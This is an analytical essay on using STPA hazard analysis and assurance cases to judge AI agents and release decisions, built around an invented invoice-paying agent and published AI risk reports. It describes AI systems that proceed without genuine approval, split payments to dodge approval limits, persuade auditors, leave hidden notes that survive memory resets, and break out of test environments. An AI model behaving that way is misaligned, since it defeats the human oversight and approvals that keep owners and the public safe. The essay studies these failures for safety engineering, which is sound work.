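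In the control structure, the owner gives orders to the agent, which gives orders to the bank. A bookkeeper keeps the list of suppliers and their account numbers. The AI developer can change the model at any time. There may be other controls, since OpenAI says on its page for business customers that administrators can restrict Astra to approved websites and applications, that confirmation policies can require a person's approval before consequential actions, and that an automated reviewer checks tool calls that may be unsafe or unauthorised. Information comes back through emails, approval requests and the bank's list of transactions.

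Each controller acts on its own picture of the situation, which STPA calls its process model. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) gives the example of a computer that shuts off a spacecraft's thrusters in midair because its process model wrongly shows that the craft has landed. The agent's process model includes which invoices are unpaid and which the owner has approved, and it can be wrong about either.

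The third step is the most mechanical. The analyst takes each control action and goes through four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| Type | Unsafe control action by the agent |
|---|---|
| Not given | It does not cancel a scheduled payment after the owner withdraws approval |
| Given wrongly | It pays an account that the owner has not approved |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It sends a payment before the owner has answered the request |
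| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It continues a monthly payment after the approved contract has ended |

Training slides from IPA, a Japanese public agency, apply the same headings to Leveson's chemical reactor, where one unsafe control action is closing the water valve while the catalyst valve is open. Whether an action is unsafe depends on the circumstances. Paying invoices is the agent's job, and is unsafe only before approval, after a withdrawal, or to the wrong account. The analyst then does the same for the owner, the bookkeeper and the bank, without yet asking how likely any of these actions is.

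### Five scenarios and the evidence for each

In the **forged change of account** scenario, an email that looks like a supplier's contains hidden instructions to send future payments to a new account, and the agent follows them. An attack success rate is useful evidence here if testers measured it on this agent with its real tools and allowed a realistic number of attempts. The firm also needs to know whether the payment software rejects any account that isn't on the supplier list, whatever the agent submits. A tester can check that by submitting such payments directly. If the software always rejects them, and the agent can't edit the list, the attack success rate matters much less for this loss. A prompt injection score wouldn't cover the other four scenarios, because none of them involves planted instructions.

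One hazard is that the agent emails the owner for approval, receives an out-of-office message and pays. The Astra card reports a similar problem in its section on cyberattacks. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking challenges, according to OpenAI, Astra often (81 per cent) tried to ask the user for permission, but sometimes (27 per cent) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, it had recognised in its reasoning that the messages were automated. Hacking challenges are very different from paying invoices, so nobody should expect the same rate in an office. But a customer who had read only the card's prompt injection results would not know about this problem. The firm could test for it by answering approval requests with automatic, vague and late replies. It would be better still to make the bank hold each payment until the owner approves it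 in separate software that the agent can't operate.

On Monday morning the owner approves an invoice for £4,000, and the agent schedules it for the five o'clock payment run. At three the supplier rings to ask where the money is, and the owner pays from the bank's phone app. The agent's copy of the bank's transactions updates only overnight, so at five it finds no payment against the invoice and pays the supplier again.

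The owner authorised one payment, but two left the account. There was no attack, and no part failed. The approval was genuine, the agent followed its instructions, the transaction list updated on schedule, and the bank carried out two valid orders. A more reliable agent would make the same mistake every time, as the reactor's computer would have.

The numbers that matter here are the delay in the transaction list and how often the owner pays by hand. If the firm has 2,000 invoices a year, the owner pays one in 50 by hand after approving it, and half of those payments come on the day of the agent's run, the firm pays about 20 invoices twice each year. Making the model more resistant to attack would not prevent these double payments. The remedy is to have the agent check the live account immediately before it pays, or to have the payment software reject a second payment for the same invoice,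 including one made by phone. A tester would show that the remedy works by paying invoices by hand at different times, right up to the start of the run.

An approval screen can hide an error. The bookkeeper mistypes an account number, and the owner's approval screen shows the supplier's name and the amount but not the account. The owner approves the payment, believing it will go to the supplier, and a stranger receives it. The firm could show the full account number and highlight changes, then plant some wrong requests among the real ones and count how many the owner catches on a normal working day. The share missed would be a failure rate for a person using that particular screen, which no test of the model could supply.

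An update can make a model more persistent. Suppose a firm's payments below £200 don't need approval, an invoice for £380 is due, and the owner is on a plane. The old model waited in such cases, but the updated one pays two instalments of £190. The best control is for the payment software to limit the total paid to each supplier. The firm should also repeat its tests after every update. The relevant figure in the card is the 19 per cent rate at which Astra pressed on after a warning, though OpenAI measured it mostly in low-stakes situations and without the controls that surround the product.

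### What the Astra workplace tests add

OpenAI's workplace tests measure something much closer to the furniture maker's hazard than a prompt injection score does. OpenAI placed Astra in realistic applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales, and gave it tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. It counted the harmful outcomes with and without the confirmation policy.

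| Outcome for GPT-6 Astra | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Service disruption | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Destructive action | 0.0% | 0.0% |

An unauthorised transaction is almost the hazard itself. The test can catch one whether the agent misread an instruction, picked the wrong payee or didn't wait for an answer, and it needs no attacker. OpenAI also reports the outcomes separately, which shows that the policy reduced unauthorised transactions by more than a third but gave no sign of reducing leaks. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks behind each figure, so the small increases in leaks and disruption could be chance.

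The furniture maker should ignore the overall rate of 3.0 per cent. It is lower than the rates for transactions and leaks, so the testers apparently used different sets of tasks for different categories, and the overall rate depends on how many tasks of each kind they wrote.

The choice of figure affects comparisons too. OpenAI tells business customers that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89 per cent less often than GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal test of computer use. In the card's workplace tests, the overall reduction is 82 per cent without the confirmation policy and 62.5 per cent with it. Customers get the agent with the policy on by default, and in that setup the reduction for unauthorised transactions is 42 per cent. The 89 per cent may come from a different version of the test, so the figures don't necessarily conflict. But a firm that wants an agent to make payments needs the comparison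 for unauthorised transactions.

Even the 4.3 per cent leaves out most of what the owner needs to know. OpenAI designed the tasks as traps, so the rate doesn't predict how often agents would make mistakes with the firm's own mail. A £5 mistake counts the same as a £50,000 one, and the rate doesn't show whether anyone noticed in time to recover the money. It also combines errors with different causes. Tidying the supplier list could help if most of the bad payments came from suppliers with similar names, but not if they came from agents that didn't wait for approval.

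Every task also had a safe route to completion, but some office tasks have none. If an invoice is due today and the only person who can approve it is unreachable, the agent has to miss the deadline. The attacks described earlier happened largely on tasks that agents could not solve by permitted means, so leaving such tasks out is a serious gap. The outcomes OpenAI reports also don't include an approved payment that is never sent, which is the hazard behind the firm's second loss.

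The test would probably miss the duplicate payment as well, because that depends on the firm's overnight update and the owner's phone, which OpenAI could hardly have included. The firm can use the 4.3 per cent as a warning that the agent will sometimes attempt payments it shouldn't, and then test whether its own limits and approvals stop them.

### STPA on AI systems

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to steal the company's code. The set-up came from a published sketch of a safety case. It includes a weaker AI model that monitors the agent, a second copy of the agent that also acts as a monitor, human auditors, and a team that can shut everything down. Mylius listed six losses and worked from 18 hazards, then chose four unsafe control actions to follow through to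 their causes:

- The team detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown, because managers want the research finished and the security staff lack the authority to overrule them.
- The software orders a reset of the agent's memory, but a bug leaves some of it intact and nothing checks.
- The agent persuades a human auditor to pass a suspicious piece of work.
- The agent makes small changes to files it may edit, leaving itself notes that survive the memory reset.

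Only the second scenario results mainly from a broken part. The third needs both a channel through which the agent can influence the auditor and an auditor open to persuasion, and a test of either one alone would miss the combination. Mylius suggests using the results of such an analysis to decide which model evaluations a developer needs. Here, they would include a test of how often the agent can change an auditor's mind and a drill that times the shutdown.

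Some of this proved realistic. Mylius's paper is from September 2025, and by the following summer, agents in tests at OpenAI and the AI Security Institute had left notes for one another. This is only mild evidence for the method, because researchers were already worried about hidden communication between AI agents, and a long enough list of scenarios will usually include something that later happens.

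In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three real projects: a Dutch system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian algorithm that learns to set insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They consulted developers on all three, but to very different degrees. The lead author had one preliminary meeting about the sepsis system and relied mainly on a published paper. They held monthly meetings for eight months on the insulin system, and eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people on the image generators.

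They found that the four steps still applied, but that an AI component's place in the control structure can change. The sepsis warning is advice if a doctor may ignore it, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on it, the warning system is in effect the controller. The same could happen at the furniture maker without anyone deciding it, because the agent controls the account if the owner approves every request unread.

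Their sepsis case also includes a hazard that an audit of the model would miss, in which a doctor misunderstands acceptably accurate warnings and makes a wrong diagnosis. Rismani and colleagues add a kind of scenario that they think traditional STPA doesn't typically consider, in which retraining, updates or wider use change what the system can do and the safeguards fall behind. The two payments of £190 are an example.

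A third project, *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), started from the measurements instead. It collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 papers and identified which part of the system each one assesses and which hazard and harm it could signal. Some measures count under more than one heading: 57.3 per cent assess the model, 42.6 per cent its output, and 25.4 per cent how people interact with the output. Few measures cover a full system, and most of those concern its environmental impact, such as energy use.

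Only 26.9 per cent of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those papers discussed where a threshold should lie. The researchers found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. Their database search only covered papers up to August 2023, and they studied measures of fairness, privacy and similar principles rather than attack success rates, so the percentages don't describe today's system cards. But the Astra card also lacks a criterion for interpreting results.

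### Do analysts find more with STPA?

The evidence for STPA is weaker than its reputation suggests. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss, but doesn't claim that it is the only way to find them. The safety case sketch used for comparison was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it was not a hard test of the method.

The most concrete result that Mylius reports comes from a pilot study at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is impressive for so little work, but the estimate was made in hindsight, and a co-author of the STPA handbook helped to write the report. The study also concerned the reliability of Google's services, which Leveson distinguishes from safety.

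Rismani, Dobbe and Moon give a sound argument that an audit of the sepsis model alone would miss the doctor's misunderstanding, but they didn't have a second team analyse the same system by another method. Diemert and Weber applied their version of STPA to three systems from the research literature and found that it worked, but they didn't compare it with a rival analysis either.

These studies are good evidence that STPA leads analysts to hazards that tests of a single component can't represent, but much weaker evidence that it works better than another systematic method applied carefully. An engineer doing a failure mode analysis of the payment agent might well write down "transaction list out of date" and find the duplicate payment that way. Mylius proposes a pilot that would help settle this, in which one or two people at an AI company would apply STPA to a single threat, compare their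 results with the hazards the company had already identified, and record the cost.

### Objections

The payment agent was an easy example because the furniture maker had decided what it was for. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so OpenAI can't know whether a customer will connect Astra to a bank account, a mailing list or a water pump. Nobody can write a control structure for every possibility.

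Rismani and colleagues had this problem with the image generators. They found a boundary around "use of the demo" too vague to tell whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they drew it around making and publishing one kind of output, such as a storyboard. They could then examine the prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish. Under this approach, the customer analyses the payments. The developer analyses what it controls, including the default confirmation policy, monitoring and updates, and tells customers what it expects them to supply.

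This answers the objection for businesses that do the analysis, but not for someone who connects an agent to a personal bank account without doing any. A developer can reduce the risk to such users by limiting what the agent can do by default. Diemert and Weber distinguish systems that change their behaviour only by choosing among options engineers have already shown to be safe from systems whose options nobody can list or check in advance, so that someone has to assess each one during operation. They were writing about conventional adaptive software, but the distinction suits agents too. An agent that can pay only listed suppliers through a single payment tool is far easier to analyse than one that can write its own program to reach the bank.

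Another objection is that the result depends on who does the analysis. An analyst who left the owner's phone app out of the control structure would never find the duplicate payment. Rismani and colleagues accept this, and recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds work separately and then compare their lists. They also concede that describing relationships in terms of control and feedback works badly for some of them, such as the influence between colleagues who make decisions together.

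Even the method's developers have found the last step hard to do well. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sets out a formal procedure for it, partly because new analysts get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Mylius defends expert judgement by arguing that there is hardly any useful data on severe AI risks. That is a fair reply to someone who wants a probability instead, but two analysts relying on their own judgement may still disagree.

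AI models could do some of the work, and Mylius hopes they will make the method cheaper. But using them adds another system with hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard analysis tool built on a language model and applies STPA to it. The hazards include a tampered system description that steers the analysis, a change in the tool's governing rules between runs, and a report emailed before validation errors are resolved.

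*Unsafe at any AUC* favours systems-theoretic methods and recommends more research on them for AI, but treats their usefulness there as an open question. It also gives the most serious warning about them, which is that an analysis is valid only inside the frame the analyst draws, and the more detailed that frame is, the more likely people are to assume the system is safe because the analysis is complete. The furniture maker could complete the diagram and the table of unsafe control actions, have every page signed, and still pay invoices twice because nobody built the live check.

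They make a similar point about the documents that AI developers already produce. Such records help when people use them to make decisions and investigate what went wrong, but can otherwise become what the sociologist Michael Power called "expensive but meaningless rituals". The same article mentions an old dispute about whether adding controls makes a complex system safer or only more complex. An extra approval step, for example, might stop some bad payments but create so many requests that the owner approves them all without reading them. Leveson's answer is to derive each control from an explicit model of the system and check it against that model, or better, to redesign the system so that the hazard can't arise. The furniture maker could, for instance, use an agent that prepares payments but has no way to send them.

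## What argument must accompany the numbers at release?

Even after a thorough hazard analysis and full testing, somebody has to decide whether the furniture maker's agent may start paying invoices. Engineers in nuclear power, rail and defence write down the reasoning behind such a decision as a safety case, or assurance case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses a British defence standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment".

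The paper describes two kinds of safety case about AI misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that a model lacks the skill to help with the harm. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model has the skill and argues that safeguards will keep people from misusing it. OpenAI can hardly make an inability case for Astra's cyberattack skills, since it placed the model at its own Critical level.

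### Claims, evidence and doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby have developed a strict form of assurance case called Assurance 2.0. It is a tree with a claim about the whole system in a stated setting at the top, subclaims below it, and evidence at the bottom. For the payment agent, the top claim might be that no payment leaves the account without the owner's authority. The subclaims might be that the payment software rejects payments to accounts that aren't on the supplier list, that it rejects a second payment for the same invoice, and that the bank holds each payment until the owner approves it.

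The subclaims together must guarantee the claim above them. This usually requires what Bloomfield and Rushby call a side-claim, here that the agent has no other way to send money. If the agent could also log in to the bank through a web browser, all three subclaims could be true and the top claim false.

They also separate what a test measured from what people want to conclude from it. A tester might find that the software rejected all 200 trial payments to unlisted accounts. To conclude that it always rejects such payments, the tester needs a further reason, such as a code review showing that every payment passes through the same check. Nobody yet has a comparable reason to conclude that a language model that refuses requests in a test will refuse them in general.

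Anyone who doubts a step in the case can attach a recorded objection, called a "defeater". The writers of the case must refute the objection or accept it as a residual risk. Refuted defeaters stay in the file so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can see how the writers answered it. In the finished case, the writers should state how safe the system is and how confident people can be in that judgement. A short "sentencing statement" gives the system's users the evaluators' reasons for accepting it and the conditions of that acceptance.

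Bloomfield and Rushby accept a case only if they can't conceive of new information that would change the verdict. Probably no current argument about a language model alone could meet that standard. An argument about a product in which ordinary software limits what the model can do might come close.

### Why a test result needs an argument

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that "testing is not enough", because people also need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety depends on. In their view, random testing and red-teaming of a model give "very low confidence".

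One of the measures they recommend helps to explain this. To judge how strongly some evidence E supports a claim C, compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

support = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Suppose a product is either like the earlier example, which one in 10,000 possible attacks reliably defeats, or one that no attack defeats. If 720 random attacks all fail, that result is certain if no attack works but still 93 per cent likely if one in 10,000 does, so it should raise someone's confidence that no attack works from 50 per cent to only 52 per cent. If 30,000 random attacks all fail, that confidence should rise from 50 per cent to 95 per cent, though the developer would publish an attack success rate of zero in both cases.

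"Very low confidence" is too sweeping for modest claims, because a few thousand trials without a failure can support them if the trials resemble real use. That resemblance needs separate evidence, since running more trials doesn't show it.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose treating the model as an untrusted part and surrounding it with guards whose behaviour people can verify. This works well for payments but less well for a chatbot. They concede that a guard that decides whether an answer about virology is dangerous probably has to be an AI model too, and it would then need its own safety argument.

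### Rebuilding a release sentence

OpenAI's statement that Astra is "significantly more robust than its predecessors" is about a model and mentions no harm. An invented developer who wanted to make a system-level claim about one harm might write this instead:

> For the next three months, our public chat product will add no more than one expected mass-casualty attack per 1,000 years by people who work alone, have no training in biology and have less than $30,000 to spend. This claim depends on refusal training, classifiers on all traffic, identity checks and account bans. Our chief executive accepts the remaining risk, within a limit the national regulator has approved. We will withdraw this claim if a jailbreak that works on most of the dangerous questions goes unfixed for 30 days, or if we find that any traffic has bypassed the classifiers.

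A critic can dispute each part of this version, although it is much less pleasant to read than the original. The sentence about who accepts the risk matters because the people who might die in an attack don't work for the company. The US military standard on system safety requires a representative of the system's users to agree formally before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. A users' representative still wouldn't speak for most of the people at risk here, so the invented claim refers to a regulator.

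The claim needs at least five subclaims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The product adds little risk from this group by any other route | Hazard analysis and capability tests |
| The safeguards run on all traffic | An audit of every way to reach the model |
| People in this group can't get enough help past the safeguards in the time they would spend | Attack success rates, hours of red-team effort, tests of account bans |
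| The company finds and closes new jailbreaks within 30 days | Drills and records of past repairs |
| The attempts that still succeed add no more than the stated risk | Estimates of how many people try, how often they succeed and how much harm they do |

The attack success rate belongs in the third row, and even there it is only part of the evidence. Astra refused 98.2 per cent of jailbreaks in severe biology. Someone who used that figure to support the third subclaim would have to record several doubts about it:

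- The jailbreaks targeted earlier GPT models, though OpenAI's test with adaptive attackers partly answers this.
- The 1.8 per cent that worked could be one method that unlocks every question, or many methods that each work once. OpenAI can point to the four private companies that looked for a severe jailbreak and found none.
- A 1.8 per cent success rate might cost an attacker an hour or a month of work, depending on how fast they can try and how soon the company bans them. The rate can't resolve this doubt.
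- SecureBio's refusal rate for the safeguarded product was only 82.9 per cent. An honest case would include this result and explain why the answers that got through weren't dangerous enough to matter.

### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, address the third doubt by measuring time instead of a success rate. Their imaginary developer wants to show that an AI assistant adds less than a chosen amount of risk by helping novices who attempt to cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as more than two weeks spent trying.

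The developer proceeds as follows.

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. A paid red team tries to get answers past the safeguards, and the developer records how long each member takes. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model).
3. Red-team members keep their accounts when they break the rules, so that the test can continue. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round a ban, and the developer adds that time to the results.
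4. A mathematical model turns the delays into an estimate of risk.
5. After release, the red team keeps looking for new attacks. If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

The model in the fourth step is

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts in a year, D is the average damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how long novices will keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The developer compares the harm when novices have no assistant to the harm when they have the protected one. Safeguards lower the risk by shifting p(t) to the right. If a novice with an unprotected model would reach some chance of success after r requests, a novice facing the safeguards reaches the same chance only after getting r requests past them, which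 takes longer.

This example uses invented figures and is simpler than the full model. Suppose novices make two attempts a year. Each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success if the novice finishes the work and no chance if the novice gives up.

| Situation | Time needed | Share who persist | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 days | 4% | 0.0004 |
| Unprotected assistant | 50 days | 50% | 0.0050 |
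| Protected assistant | 150 days | 10% | 0.0010 |

The protected assistant adds 0.0006 attacks a year, or one in about 1,700 years, which is within the rebuilt claim's limit of one in 1,000 years. But if 20 per cent of novices, rather than 10 per cent, would persist for 150 days, it adds 0.0016 a year, or one in 625 years. That exceeds the limit, so the developer should not release it. The two results differ only in a guess about how many novices would persist, which Clymer and colleagues would get by surveying experts. The model and its safeguards are the same in both.

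They call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and list six assumptions, "some of which are false", though they think a developer can make all of them conservative. The model assumes, for instance, that the number of attempts stays the same each year and that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, but a very capable assistant might also tempt people who would otherwise never have tried. The model also treats attempts as independent, which they aren't if novices share a jailbreak.

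To check whether a month is soon enough for repairs, they simulated a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the assistant answer any question as if it had no safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices still had months of work to do. That reasoning fails where a few answers can lead to great harm within days, as is probably true of some cyberattacks. They leave such threats as an open problem.

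The weakest part of Clymer and colleagues' argument may be the claim that the safeguards will stay in place throughout. Their only evidence is the developer's own procedures and the observation that no outsider seems likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. They overlook the possibility that the developer leaves the safeguards off by mistake.

### Anthropic's risk reports

That had already begun at Anthropic when Clymer and colleagues published their paper. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". For its more capable models, the argument relied heavily on classifiers that block dangerous answers. Anthropic described a bounty of up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak and more than 100 active hackers a month. It also listed who could use the models without the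 classifiers: up to 10,000 people at a life sciences company, users with US security clearances, and a few hundred others.

The list left out about 50,000 contractors. Anthropic disclosed in August that the classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate the answers (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026, and covered about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many couldn't have screened out even a fairly unskilled attacker.

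Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed on the platforms in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. The gap may well have done no harm, although the search could only find what Sonnet 5 recognised. But any attack success rate that Anthropic measured on the classifiers during those eleven months, however accurate, did not apply to the contractors' traffic. The failure belongs in the second row of the table above, and no jailbreak test would have found it.

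METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined another section of the February report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. It thought the evidence in the report was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully.

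A written argument makes this kind of criticism possible. If Anthropic had published only the words "very low", METR could have agreed or disagreed, but it couldn't have said which step was weak.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is closer to an assurance case. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It then lists ways the argument could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes a review by Claude, which is hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model. Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from very low to low.

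Reviewers of the August report worked under different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

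The greater access led to a sharper disagreement. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

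The terms also leave Anthropic much control over which questions outsiders examine. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest, could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

### Leveson's objection and the Nimrod

In a 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson argued that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will mostly notice evidence that it is. Hazard analysts avoid some of this bias because their task is to find ways the system could do harm. She also complained that there was little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents.

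Her best example was an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, minutes after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in 2009 that escaped fuel had most likely touched a very hot air duct. The danger dated from modifications made decades earlier.

BAE Systems had recently prepared a Nimrod safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The company had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry when it handed over the work. Haddon-Cave found that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

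The inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People were inferring safety from a low failure rate. Those writing the safety case already believed its conclusion, so they treated the work as filling in forms.

Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases. He proposed calling them "risk cases", making them much shorter, and having the people who run the equipment, rather than outside contractors, write them. Bloomfield and Rushby also accept much of the criticism, and name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of assurance. Remedies include defeaters, independent reviewers and "counter-cases", in which someone argues for the opposite conclusion. A developer can also start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it, which is close to what Leveson recommends.

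These remedies should help, but they depend on somebody thinking of the right doubt. "Do the classifiers run on the contractors' traffic?" is easy to answer once someone has asked it. Mylius argues that a safety case can't give high assurance unless a systematic hazard analysis comes first, because otherwise nobody can be confident that the case covers all the significant risks. On this view, Leveson's methods and safety cases need to be used together, with the analysis used to find the doubts and the case to record whether anybody resolved them.

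### What the authorities ask for

The European Union comes closest to requiring an assurance case. Its AI Act puts duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, and Meta declined. Signatories must define levels of risk in advance, decide which are acceptable, and leave a safety margin for error. They may go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable.

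The Code also requires developers to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. In it, the developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe how it made the decision, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Those conditions are the withdrawal condition in the rebuilt claim. The developer can include an attack success rate as evidence, but not as the justification itself. Developers write their own criteria for what is acceptable, which weakens the requirement.

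Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly this month, after their agents broke out of test environments.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, emphasises disclosure over argument. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessment of these risks and describe the role of outside evaluators.

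The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation by a large developer. An accurate refusal rate could arguably mislead if a company presented it as proof that a catastrophic risk was under control, but the good-faith exception would protect many honest overstatements. Anthropic says its Risk Report uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense and that separate documents address the legal definition, so readers can't assume the two assessments match.

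The Federal Trade Commission is using its much older powers against unfair and deceptive business practices. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the commission was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The subpoenas don't mean that either company broke the law.

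The commission's long-standing policy on advertising suggests how it might judge a failure rate. Advertisers need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and if they say that tests prove something, the tests have to prove it. It is less clear whether a system card counts as advertising. A product page that cites a test result as the reason customers can trust a model's judgement looks much more like advertising.

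Texas has already acted over an advertised error rate. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarizes patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024 the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement after an investigation found that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

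To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, qualified people must check about 300,000 summaries against the patients' records and find no severe errors, which also requires a definition of "severe". For five years, the settlement requires Pieces to explain what any advertised metric means and how it calculated the figure, or to have an independent auditor substantiate its claims. Pieces must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products. A hospital needs that information as well as the rate, because even a correct rate wouldn't show whether a doctor would notice a severe error before acting on it.
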